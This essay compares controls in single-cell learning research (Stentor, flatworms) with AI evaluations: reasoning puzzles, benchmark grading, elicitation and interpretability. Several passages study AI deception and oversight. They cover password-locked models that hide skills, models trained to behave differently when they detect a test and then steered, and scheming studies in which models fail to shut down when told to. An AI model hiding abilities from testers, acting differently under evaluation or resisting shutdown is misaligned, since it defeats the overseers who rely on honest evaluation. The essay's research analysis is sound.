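Researchers seldom know the power of a new test, but they can at least check that they have the right subject and conditions, ran enough cases, and scored them correctly. A positive control, a case known to show the effect, checks much of this at once. If that case also shows no effect, something is wrong with the test.

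### The wrong Stentor

Jennings saw that irritated *Stentor roeseli* let go only after bending, changing their ciliary beat and contracting. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *The 120-Year-Old Debate*, finding a new place to attach is risky and uses a lot of energy, so it makes sense for the cell to try other things first.

In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh tried to recast Jennings's experiment as Pavlovian conditioning. They used a prod with a needle as the conditioned stimulus and carmine, the red powder Jennings had used to irritate his cells, as the unconditioned stimulus. They could not get *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, which can anchor itself but strongly prefers to swim. Their cells swam off soon after the carmine reached them in every experimental condition. Reynierse wrote that Jennings's account "makes good reading" but had not proved reproducible.

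A cell that leaves almost at once can't show what it would have done if it had stayed. Reynierse and Walsh were also looking for a link between two stimuli, whereas Jennings had described a sequence of responses to one repeated irritant. Even with the right species, a failure to find conditioning would not have refuted that sequence. Gershman and colleagues think specialists were less critical of the experiment because its result was the one those specialists expected.

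Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, used the right species, which a supplier had collected from a pond at a golf club in Manchester. They nearly failed as well. Carmine rarely provoked any avoidance, perhaps because its composition has changed since Jennings's day. They tried alumina, glass and sand before finding that tiny polystyrene beads, in water containing the poison sodium azide, worked reliably. If they had given up after the carmine, Jennings would have had a second failed replication against him, this time with the correct species. (Jensen's use of far more bacteria than Gelber is another case of changed conditions.)

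They released pulses of beads from a needle beside the cell's mouth and made 57 video recordings over 18 days. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but all 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent away or changed their ciliary beat at some point. Among cells that both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases.

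Dexter and colleagues compared each count with the 50% expected by chance. That is a reasonable baseline for testing which of two responses comes first, so the last result is good evidence of an order. It is a poor baseline for the other two results, because a common response will usually occur before detachment whether or not there is an order.

### Is the sequence learning?

Gershman and colleagues say one could interpret this changing response to one stimulus as an elementary form of learning. But the stimulus may not have stayed the same. In the published sequences, 26 of the 44 cells detached after a single pulse, so they must have gone through their responses while the same beads drifted around them. With repeated pulses, beads and azide may have built up. A cell that bends at a low dose, contracts at a higher one and detaches at an even higher one would produce the same sequence without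 remembering anything.

One of the 2019 results even counts slightly against learning. After each contraction, about half of the remaining cells detached, however many times they had contracted already. If cells were learning that contraction doesn't help, they should have become more likely to leave each time. (The pooled figure could hide some learning, because the cells readiest to leave go first.)

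Dexter and colleagues themselves call the behaviour a form of decision-making, "distinct from habituation or conditioning". In *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, Williams quotes the cell biologist Wallace Marshall, who also describes it as choosing among responses in a defined order. This seems right, because nobody showed that the change outlasted the encounter or was specific to the beads, so it does not meet Brette's definition of learning. Jennings was right about what the cells do, but whether they learn from being irritated is still open. To find out, one could give some cells several mild pulses and others plain water, rinse and rest them all, and compare their responses to the same new pulse.

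### Flatworms that did not learn

A recent failure is much harder to attribute to using the wrong species. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026) tried to repeat the experiments in which flatworms supposedly learned to contract at a light that came before a shock. A 1973 review had counted 36 successes and seven failures with this method.

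Kelso and colleagues first followed Allan Jacobson's 1960s procedure because it had the best controls. Twelve worms of the original species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, got five blocks of 25 trials. Each trial had three seconds of light ending in a one-second shock. Another 12 worms got the lights and shocks separately, in random order. They then tried a procedure that James and colleagues at the University of Tasmania had just reported as successful, and two new pairings that used ultraviolet light.

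The table gives the average change in the trained worms' responses to the first stimulus. The intervals for the first four rows follow from the published test statistics.

| Procedure | Trained worms | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson's light and shock | 12 *G. dorotocephala* | −0.02 per block | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| James's light and shock | 30 *G. dorotocephala*, bought | −0.86 per day | −2.1 to 0.4 |
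| James's light and shock | 6 *G. dorotocephala*, from Michigan | −0.33 per day | −1.4 to 0.7 |
| James's light and shock | 6 *S. mediterranea* | −1.75 per day | −3.5 to 0.0 |
| Weak ultraviolet and shock | 18 *G. dorotocephala* | −0.07 per block | −0.22 to 0.08 |
| White light and strong ultraviolet | 6 *G. dorotocephala* | −0.67 per block | −1.80 to 0.47 |
| White light and strong ultraviolet | 6 *S. mediterranea* | −0.67 per block | −1.94 to 0.60 |

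Jacobson's worms had gained 1.40 responses per block, or between five and six responses from the first block to the last. The result in the first row rules out a gain anywhere near that size under these conditions. The −0.02 may be a share of trials rather than a count, since whole-number counts would be unlikely to vary so little. In that case the worms lost about half a response per block, which doesn't change the conclusion. The size of the difference between the new result and the old one is less certain. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.14 to 2.70 responses per block, mainly because Jacobson's slope comes from only five published averages.

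A flat or falling slope doesn't quite exclude learning, because worms may get used to the light while they learn that it predicts a shock. Comparing the trained worms with the unpaired worms deals with this problem but gives a less precise estimate. In James's procedure, the daily trends of the two groups could have differed by as much as 0.8 contractions or 1.9 turns. Kelso and colleagues also used a computer to measure how much the light changed each worm's shape. On that measure, the trained worms' average slope was 0.33, and the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −0.35 to 1.1. So the study rules out learning as strong as Jacobson reported, but not a modest effect of pairing.

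Kelso and colleagues did not run a positive control with animals known to learn. The closest they had was the shock, which a worm can react to without learning anything. Two observers agreed in 87% of trials about whether a worm had contracted when shocked, so they could recognise a clear contraction. They did much worse with the responses to light. In Jacobson's procedure, both observers saw a contraction in only 22% of the trials in which at least one did.

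The best positive control would be the Tasmanian worms. James's group trained them in round dishes, whereas Kelso's worms were trained in straight lanes. The Tasmanian worms may also be a different species, since they came from Australian ponds, although a supplier sold them as *G. dorotocephala*. An experimenter could first try to reproduce the Tasmanian result with the same kind of worms and dishes, then change one thing at a time. Kelso and colleagues argue that such consistent failures make a simple procedural explanation unlikely, but nearly all the failures shared one laboratory's water, handling and lanes. Their doubts about the old procedures are better supported, and they rightly don't conclude that flatworms cannot learn.

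### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail on hard enough puzzles (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had room to continue. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

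One of the critics' two main objections was that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held three people in the larger puzzles, which makes the crossing impossible with more than five pairs. Failures on those puzzles are not evidence about a model's ability, because no model could have solved them.

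*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, so larger puzzles of this kind are not always harder. But Apple had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models Apple tested had also done badly on small, solvable crossings. Like Reynierse and Walsh, the replicators tested a different subject from the original study, so they did not show that the models Apple tested could have done as well.

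The other objection was that the models ran out of space, or stopped early because they predicted they would. They could write at most about 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. If a move takes ten tokens, eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens and ten disks about 10,000, and the list of moves alone doesn't exceed the limit until 13 disks. The reasoning has to fit too, but there was plenty of room at eight disks, where the models were already failing. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it also began to fail at about eight disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, breaking the rules at move 23 of a 127-move solution, an error that wasn't caused by running out of space.

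There is a duller explanation for the sudden collapse. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) links failure to the length of the solution, because small errors compound. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(whole solution right) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

If the model gets each move right with probability p = 99.9%, it solves the whole puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its score falls sharply even though it is equally accurate on every move. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove this problem, since every move still has to be right. A better test would start the model at random points in puzzles of different sizes and compare how often it gets the next move wrong.

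The number of attempts matters too. Apple took 25 samples per puzzle size, and a model that fails all 25 could still have a true success rate of up to 11% (at 95% confidence). Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten trials per size, which raises that limit to 26%.

Some reasoning models of 2025 did make mistakes when they wrote out long Tower of Hanoi solutions, and lack of space doesn't explain all of those mistakes. The drop in effort may also be real, since Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles. But the sweeping conclusion about problem-solving does not hold. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, note that AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

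### Right answers marked wrong

Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Several more of its answers had seemed wrong until the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle mistakes. Astra's answer was right in every such case.

Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem for a different reason. It repeatedly hit its output limit and gave no valid answer. It solved the same problem in the run without web access, so the critics' objection to the Apple study applies here. Each model had only one full run under each condition, so one such failure counted as a wrong answer.

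Wrong marking can badly distort scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check 308 supposed model errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

Some of the corrected scores are probably too high, however. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong on every attempt. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions, and the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 failures alone would have raised it to about 82%. The removals may all have been justified, but nobody looked as hard for flaws in the questions the model had passed. The result for CMT-Benchmark,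 on condensed matter physics, is more convincing because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions. They kept 49, many after repairs, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### Getting a model to try

Even a fair test with correct marking can miss an ability if the tester asks for it badly. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for example through clearer instructions, tools, more time, repeated attempts or extra training. Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. On the corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 79% of its attempts but solved 91% of the questions at least once in four attempts. Chandra and colleagues expect that feedback from a physicist would substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested, though they did not try it.

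The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give an account of capability that explains why this effort matters. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed by trying. A failure is therefore weak evidence when the model wasn't really trying, just as staying on the sofa doesn't show that someone can't run a mile. One lucky success isn't enough to show a capability either, because the success must be reliable.

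It is hard to tell when a model is trying. If testers conclude that a model didn't try just because it failed, no failure can count as evidence that the model lacks a capability. They need separate signs of effort, such as whether the model stays on the task, uses its tools and gives a complete answer. These signs are imperfect, since a model hiding an ability could show all of them.

### When to stop

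A negative result is sometimes due to poor elicitation, as the carmine example shows, but people can also use that explanation to defend any claim indefinitely. To prevent this, the tester should decide in advance how much elicitation would be enough.

1. Choose the lowest success rate that would matter, and list the elicitation methods and the budget.
2. Run a positive control. One option is a model that its developers have trained to hide a known skill unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods can't recover the skill without the password, improve them before testing anything else.
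3. Tune the methods on practice tasks, and stop when the budget runs out or when several new methods in a row bring no real gain.
4. Run the final test on fresh tasks, and have experts check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

The positive control also helps to decide how many tasks to run. Let r be the lowest success rate that matters and s the share of known successes that the test picks up. If the model fails every task, the tester can exclude a success rate of r with 95% confidence after

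n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s × r)

independent tasks. For r = 5% and a perfect test, that is 59 tasks. If the test recovers the hidden skill on only 80% of the tasks that the model can do with the password, it is 74. This assumes that the test would miss the ability in question about as often as it misses the hidden one.

If the model passes none of them, the tester can conclude that this model, with these methods and this budget, succeeds less than 5% of the time. Anyone who still thinks the elicitation was poor should have to name a better method, predict how much it will help and try it on new tasks. The objection to Reynierse and Walsh met this standard, because it named another species and the sequence appeared when someone tested that species. The objection that Kelso's flatworms were in the wrong dishes could also meet it if someone did the experiment.

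## What evidence about mechanism adds

The arguments over Kelso's flatworms and Apple's puzzles were about behaviour, and critics could always ask for another test. Looking inside the system sometimes settles such arguments faster. Biologists can record a cell's voltage or block one of its enzymes, and researchers with access to a model's weights can read and change its activations.

But evidence from inside a cell doesn't automatically support a claim about its behaviour. Every lasting change in a cell, including fatigue, has some chemical basis, so a list of molecules that change while someone taps a *Stentor* is little help in deciding whether the cell is learning. Such evidence helps when the rival explanations place the change in different parts of the cell, or predict different results from altering one part. Otherwise it is mostly a chemical description of the same behaviour.

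### What the tapping experiments already rule out

Habituation in *Stentor* is a good case to start with because the behavioural evidence is strong. *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues, 2024) lists ten hallmarks that biologists use to recognise habituation in animals, only some of which help to exclude fatigue.

| What happens in *Stentor* | What fatigue predicts |
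|---|---|
| Cells that ignore weak taps still contract at a strong tap or at light | Weak responses to everything |
| Cells stop responding sooner when the taps are weak | Strong taps cause more contractions, so they should exhaust cells sooner |
| The number of taps matters, and the number of contractions doesn't | The number of contractions should matter |
| Responses return after a rest | The same |
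| Cells stop responding sooner in a second series of taps | The same, if the rest was too short |

Recovery alone is not evidence of learning, since tired cells recover too. The effect of tap strength is more informative. Rajan, Chudinov and Marshall (2023), in *Studying Habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, tapped cells once a minute by striking a metal ruler under the dish. The cells habituated within an hour when each tap pushed the ruler down about a millimetre, but not when it pushed the ruler down three or four millimetres. If the cells had stopped contracting because they were tired, the strongly tapped ones should have stopped first.

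The effect of frequency is harder to interpret. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, biologists gave cells 60 taps at intervals of one, two or three minutes. After an hour's rest, responses had returned to 70%, 47% and 33% of their original level respectively. Fatigue would suggest that the cells tapped every minute should recover least, because they had the least time to rest between taps. But 60 taps at three-minute intervals take three hours instead of one, so the total time changed too. No experiment can vary the interval while holding both the number of taps and the total time constant.

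### Which part of the cell changes

Electrical recordings can show which step of the cell's response changes during habituation, which these experiments cannot. A tap on a *Stentor* first causes a small voltage change, called the receptor potential. If this is large enough, it triggers a full electrical pulse, which lets in calcium and makes the cell contract. The biologist David Wood found in his recordings that the receptor potential shrinks during habituation while the pulse stays almost the same, as Rajan, Makushok and colleagues recount in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2023). Exhausted contractile fibres would not shrink the receptor potential, so the change must come earlier, where the cell senses the tap.

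The remaining possibility is that the tapped receptors wear out. Wood's work also counts against this, because stimulating one region of the surface habituates the whole cell. In this case, evidence from inside the cell does strengthen the behavioural claim, because the rival explanations predicted changes in different places.

Eckert and colleagues simulated networks in which a stimulus turns on both a response and a "memory" molecule that suppresses the response. A single unit could habituate, but they could not make it respond to frequency in the right way. Linking two units solved the problem, and the best linked network reproduced all seven hallmarks that require only one kind of stimulus. Three other linked networks behaved similarly. The simulations give good reason to doubt that a cell is too simple to habituate as animals do, but they also mean that we can't use the hallmarks to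 determine which network a real cell has.

### Abrupt changes behind a smooth average

Averages can also hide how a cell learns. Suppose four cells each have a 90% chance of contracting in response to a tap, and each switches abruptly to a 10% chance at a different time.

| Cell | Tap 1 | Tap 3 | Tap 5 | Tap 7 | Tap 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
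| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The average falls steadily, although no cell ever has a 50% chance of contracting. Four cells that all declined gradually would give the same bottom row. To tell the two cases apart, one has to follow individual cells. If every cell had a 50% chance at tap 5, its responses to taps 5 and 6 would match only half the time. In the table they match 82% of the time, because each cell is either mostly responding or mostly not. (A model's average score can also rise smoothly with the number of examples in its prompt, even if its answer to each question flips suddenly from wrong to right.)

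Rajan, Makushok and colleagues looked for the tap at which each cell's rate of contraction changed most. Twenty of the 22 cells had a statistically significant step. Because searching for the best dividing point makes a step easier to find, they ran the same search on each cell's responses in scrambled order, and the steps were much weaker. But scrambling removes a gradual decline as well as an abrupt one, so they also simulated cells that followed the group's smooth average. The real cells fitted a single step better than the simulated ones, but some simulated cells also appeared to have steps, so the researchers conceded that they could not strictly rule out a gradual change.

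The simulated cells all followed the same curve, which made them a rather easy rival to beat. Real cells might each decline gradually at their own pace. The 2026 study allowed for this by fitting a separate curve to each cell:

chance of contracting = a + (i − a) / (1 + (s/K)ⁿ).

Here, s is the number of taps so far, i is the initial chance, a is the final chance, K is the number of taps to the halfway point and n is the steepness. In one group tapped every minute, K was typically 11 and n was 11.6. A cell with those values makes most of its change between taps 9 and 13. With taps every two minutes, n was about 2 in most groups, which would spread the same change over roughly taps 4 to 34.

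So habituation seems to be abrupt in some conditions and fairly gradual in others. Even that is uncertain, because n ranged from 3.0 to 11.6 among four groups that had all received the same taps up to that point. How abrupt habituation is matters for the mechanism, because a cell's response should fade gradually if it modified its receptors one at a time, whereas an abrupt switch would require the cell to coordinate them.

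### Is relearning separate from recovery?

The same study is also the best evidence that *Stentor* has more than one kind of memory. The biologists kept 20 to 30 cells in each dish, and a solenoid underneath tapped the dish automatically. The cells received 60 taps, rested for one to five hours, and then received 60 more. People scored the contractions from video. There was little room for observer bias because a contracting *Stentor* loses over half its length within a hundredth of a second. With 100 cells in each of 12 conditions, there were 144,000 responses in total.

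After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute took 36% fewer taps to get halfway through their second decline. If incomplete recovery were the only cause, the cells that had recovered least should have seemed to relearn fastest. But the correlation between recovery and faster relearning was close to zero (−0.07), which suggests two separate processes. This evidence is not conclusive, because a noisy estimate for each cell would also weaken the correlation.

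The reviewers' objections were mild. One reviewer was persuaded that relearning was real but asked why one condition (taps every two minutes, then an hour's rest) looked so different from the others. The researchers traced this to the fitted curve, whose steepness was below 1 for that condition. They also agreed to make their conclusions about how the faster relearning fades more open-ended.

The explanation of the odd condition raises a bigger worry, which is that the two curves could fail to overlap partly because of the formula used to fit them. A partly recovered cell with only one memory would start its second series partway down the first curve, where its response is already falling, but a fitted curve with a steepness above 1 always starts flat. The researchers could check for this problem by simulating cells with one memory and incomplete recovery, and analyzing the simulated responses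 the same way. If the simulated curves overlapped, the case for a second memory would be much stronger.

### Calcium and blocked protein synthesis

For *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Marshall and others gave cells cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Animals need new proteins to form lasting memories, so, according to UCSF, the researchers expected the treated cells to learn badly. Instead, the cells habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer. Marshall said that biologists had long thought "forming a memory meant making a molecule, and forgetting meant losing it".

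This was surprising compared with animals, but it fits a model from the same laboratory that Rajan and Marshall had already described in *Cellular cognition*. In that model, taps inactivate touch receptors and the cell recovers by making new ones, so a cell that can't replace its receptors should run short of working ones sooner and take longer to recover.

The drugs might also produce this behavior by slowly poisoning the cells, which would then contract less and less during the session and recover poorly afterwards. An experimenter can rule this out by checking that drugged cells still contract at a strong tap after habituating, and that untapped drugged cells respond normally to their first weak tap.

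Drugs that block kinases and phosphatases, the enzymes that add phosphate tags to proteins and remove them, had the opposite effect and made the cells worse at habituating. General weakness is a poor explanation, because weakened cells should contract less. The best-known of these drugs, KN-93, inhibits CaMKII, a calcium-activated enzyme that neurons use to strengthen synapses. But KN-93 also blocks calcium channels, so the result is better evidence that calcium matters than that CaMKII does. KN-92 is a natural control because it is a similar compound that shares some of KN-93's side effects but has little effect on CaMKII.

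In a more targeted experiment, described in the published abstract in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, reducing the amount of one calcium-binding protein made cells habituate faster. This result also has a rival explanation. The fibres that contract a *Stentor* are made of proteins from the same broad family, so the reduction may have weakened them. Weaker fibres could look like faster learning, unless the cells responded normally at the start.

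Cells use calcium and phosphate tags for many purposes, so finding them in both these cells and neurons doesn't make habituation any more like human learning. The drug experiments are more useful than a list of proteins because they changed how quickly the cells habituated and recovered.

### Decoding a property and showing that a model uses it

A probe on a language model is like that list of proteins. It can show that the model's activations contain some information, but the rest of the model may not use it. For example, a probe might decode the length of a film review from a model that is classifying the review as positive or negative. To find out whether length affects the classification, a researcher could remove the information (ablation) or add a vector that changes it (steering), then see whether the classification changes. High probe scores for evaluation awareness likewise don't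 show whether that information affects what the model does.

Researchers have learned more about the mechanism of in-context learning. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text as it processes each new token. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "Rud" followed "Baz" earlier in the prompt and "Baz" appears again, an induction head finds what came after the first "Baz" and makes "Rud" more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it.

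Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form early in training, at about the time when models suddenly get better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as learning a rule from labelled examples.

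Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested that kind of learning in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, removing a small share of the heads lowered scores on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models did about as well as they would have with no examples, so they mainly lost the benefit of the examples. This is more convincing than a complete collapse would have been, because removing heads can damage a model in general, just as a drug can poison a cell.

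*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) suggests that induction heads are less central than earlier work implied. It compared them in 12 models with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these began as induction heads during training, so the two groups overlap, and removing one can remove part of the other. Copying is probably a stage on the way to in-context learning and not the whole mechanism, so tests such as the one with invented word endings are still necessary.

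### Steering a model away from "this is a test"

Steering can also show whether a representation of being tested affects behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues first trained a model to behave differently in tests. They trained it on documents saying that it writes type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in real use, then reinforced the habit with further training. The documents also taught the model that a particular cue always meant a test.

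They then added a steering vector to the model's activations, and the model behaved as it did in real use even when the cue was present. They had built the vector from the original model, before this training, so it could not simply be a "no type hints" direction learned along with the habit. This makes it more likely that the trained model was using a representation of testing that already existed.

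A vector that happened to discourage type hints could give the same result. Two possible controls are to ask the steered model for type hints directly, to see whether it writes them as readily as before, and to add random vectors of the same size. The experiment also shows only that steering works on a habit researchers deliberately trained. A model that had developed such a habit on its own might rely on several representations, and steering one of them might not be enough.

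### Injected thoughts

Anthropic's 2025 introspection experiments needed similar controls. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for "dust", for instance, Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before writing the injected word, and named the right concept, in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

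But an injection might make a model answer yes to anything, which would be a kind of sensitization. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong before the model detected any of them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 a vaguer question, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept raised the share of yeses from 20% to 42%, or about 11 extra yeses in 50 trials. Only two of the answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept, so most of the increase looks like sensitization.

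Unrelated questions may also be too different from the real one to reveal every bias. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found little sign that injections make models say yes in general. But they also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. With injections at many layers, the models said yes to such questions as often as to questions about themselves. The injections may have made the models more likely to agree with any claim about injected thoughts. Similarly, a cell that had become irritable only to vibrations would pass a control that used light.

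Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models were just noticing that something was unusual. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injection here too. This alone proves little, because the models could choose only between an injection and nothing, and the prompt had in fact pushed a thought on them. But when Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. That is good evidence against introspection in these models, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

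A model is unlikely to guess "dust" by chance, but two separate effects of the injection could together produce that answer. The injection could disturb the model enough to make it say yes, and the "dust" vector could then make "dust" the easiest word to name. Lindsey's results with random vectors count against this explanation if any disturbance of the same size would make the model say yes, but meaningful vectors may disturb a model more than random ones.

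A better question is one that a model can't answer correctly just by saying yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a test in which researchers showed a model several sentences, injected a concept into one and asked which. Even success on this test wouldn't show that the model represents its own states, because Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations get too large could also detect injections. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find the components that produce the reports, then check whether those components respond to the size of the disturbance or to what it represents.

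## Where the comparison between cells and models fails

Shocks can make a cell react to almost any stimulus, and injected vectors can make a model agree with odd claims, so similar controls help with both. But a model can be restored to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a trained cell, and unlike a *Paramecium*, it may have been trained on text about Pavlov's experiments. Some of the biologists' controls are therefore easier to run on models than on cells, while others are harder or no longer make sense.

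### The case for borrowing from animal research

Rane and colleagues (2025) propose five principles in *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*. Testers should design controls as if they were trying to refute their own claim, vary the materials, study how a model fails, keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about mechanism, and fit the test to the subject. To illustrate the first principle, they describe chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching a sample more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that the animals had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures and had no general idea of a match.

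Rane and colleagues applied the principles to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by testing transitive inference, the ability to work out that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. When the prompt stated the comparisons, accuracy was 97% for seven animals in their true order of size, 92% for random strings and 78% for animals in reverse order. They then used a task designed for animals, in which the model chose between two words at a time and was told only whether each choice was correct. The seven words had a hidden order. The model learned each of the six neighbouring pairs within five trials, but scored 40% on new pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

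They conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability to make such inferences, which is stronger than the results support. The reversed animal task contradicts what the model learned in training, so failing it may only reflect strong prior knowledge, as with flipped labels. In the word task, nothing tells the model that the words form an order, and pairwise comparisons don't always imply one. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. A model that didn't assume an order would score 50%. The tester could check this by telling the model in half of the runs that the words are ranked. An animal's success on the task is also ambiguous, because psychologists can model it using only associations and rewards.

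Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for people can underestimate other systems as well as overestimate them. Early experiments suggested that dogs lose track of hidden objects. But the experimenters had carried a treat behind a screen in a container, left the treat there, and then distracted the dogs by showing them the empty container. Language models have likewise struggled with sums like 100100100 + 999999, because they read common groups of digits as single units. They do much better when testers minimise that problem.

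The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in a 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Her written account, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes a dispute about babies. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies who had watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred a puppet that helped it to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helpful scenes. When they changed which scenes included the bouncing, the babies' preference changed to match. One of the original researchers answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Unlike Gelber's critics after 1958, these researchers kept running experiments, and the dispute continued for 17 years.

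*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming ("covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals") with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs, much as Clever Hans's questioners had cued the horse's answers.

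Summerfield and colleagues think that many scheming studies also lack controls. For example, when some models are told both to finish their task at all costs and to shut down, they do not always shut down. The researchers suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, its failure to shut down is poor evidence that it is trying to survive. This is a good way to test why a model fails to shut down, but the failure is still a failure to shut down even if confusion caused it.

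All these proposals draw on animals, infants or both, and none uses the disputes over learning in single cells. Voudouris and colleagues mention bacteria and slime moulds only in a list of organisms whose cognition people now study. According to Scientific American, some AI researchers are interested in simple organisms, but as a source of ideas for systems that don't imitate brains.

### Five differences

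| Difference | What becomes easier | What becomes harder | What loses its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model may have read about the test | Writing new versions of it | Finding a subject that is new to the test | A pass on the textbook version |
| Testers can reset and copy a model | Starting every group from the same state | Getting independent subjects | Random assignment and rest between trials |
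| A model can describe itself in words | Checking that it understood the task | Telling a true report from a learned phrase | The assumption that the subject can't guess the hypothesis |
| Developers train models to score well | Getting the subject to take part | Telling an ability from skill at tests | Matching groups for hunger |
| Developers can record a model's history, but nobody can fully know a cell's | Looking up what it has met before | Checking this without the developer's help | Counting cell divisions |

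The problem of prior reading is clearest when testers give models famous experiments. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine rodent tasks into text, including a water maze and a box with levers. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for an agent that moved at random. The prompt didn't explain the tasks, but it told the model that it was in a behavioural experiment and should repeat whatever earned a reward. Rats get no such instructions, and the model has almost certainly read about these mazes. A tester could reverse the usual rules. For example, in the box where rats learn to run from a warning signal, the model could avoid the shock only by staying put. If it still did well, it would have to be learning from the feedback.

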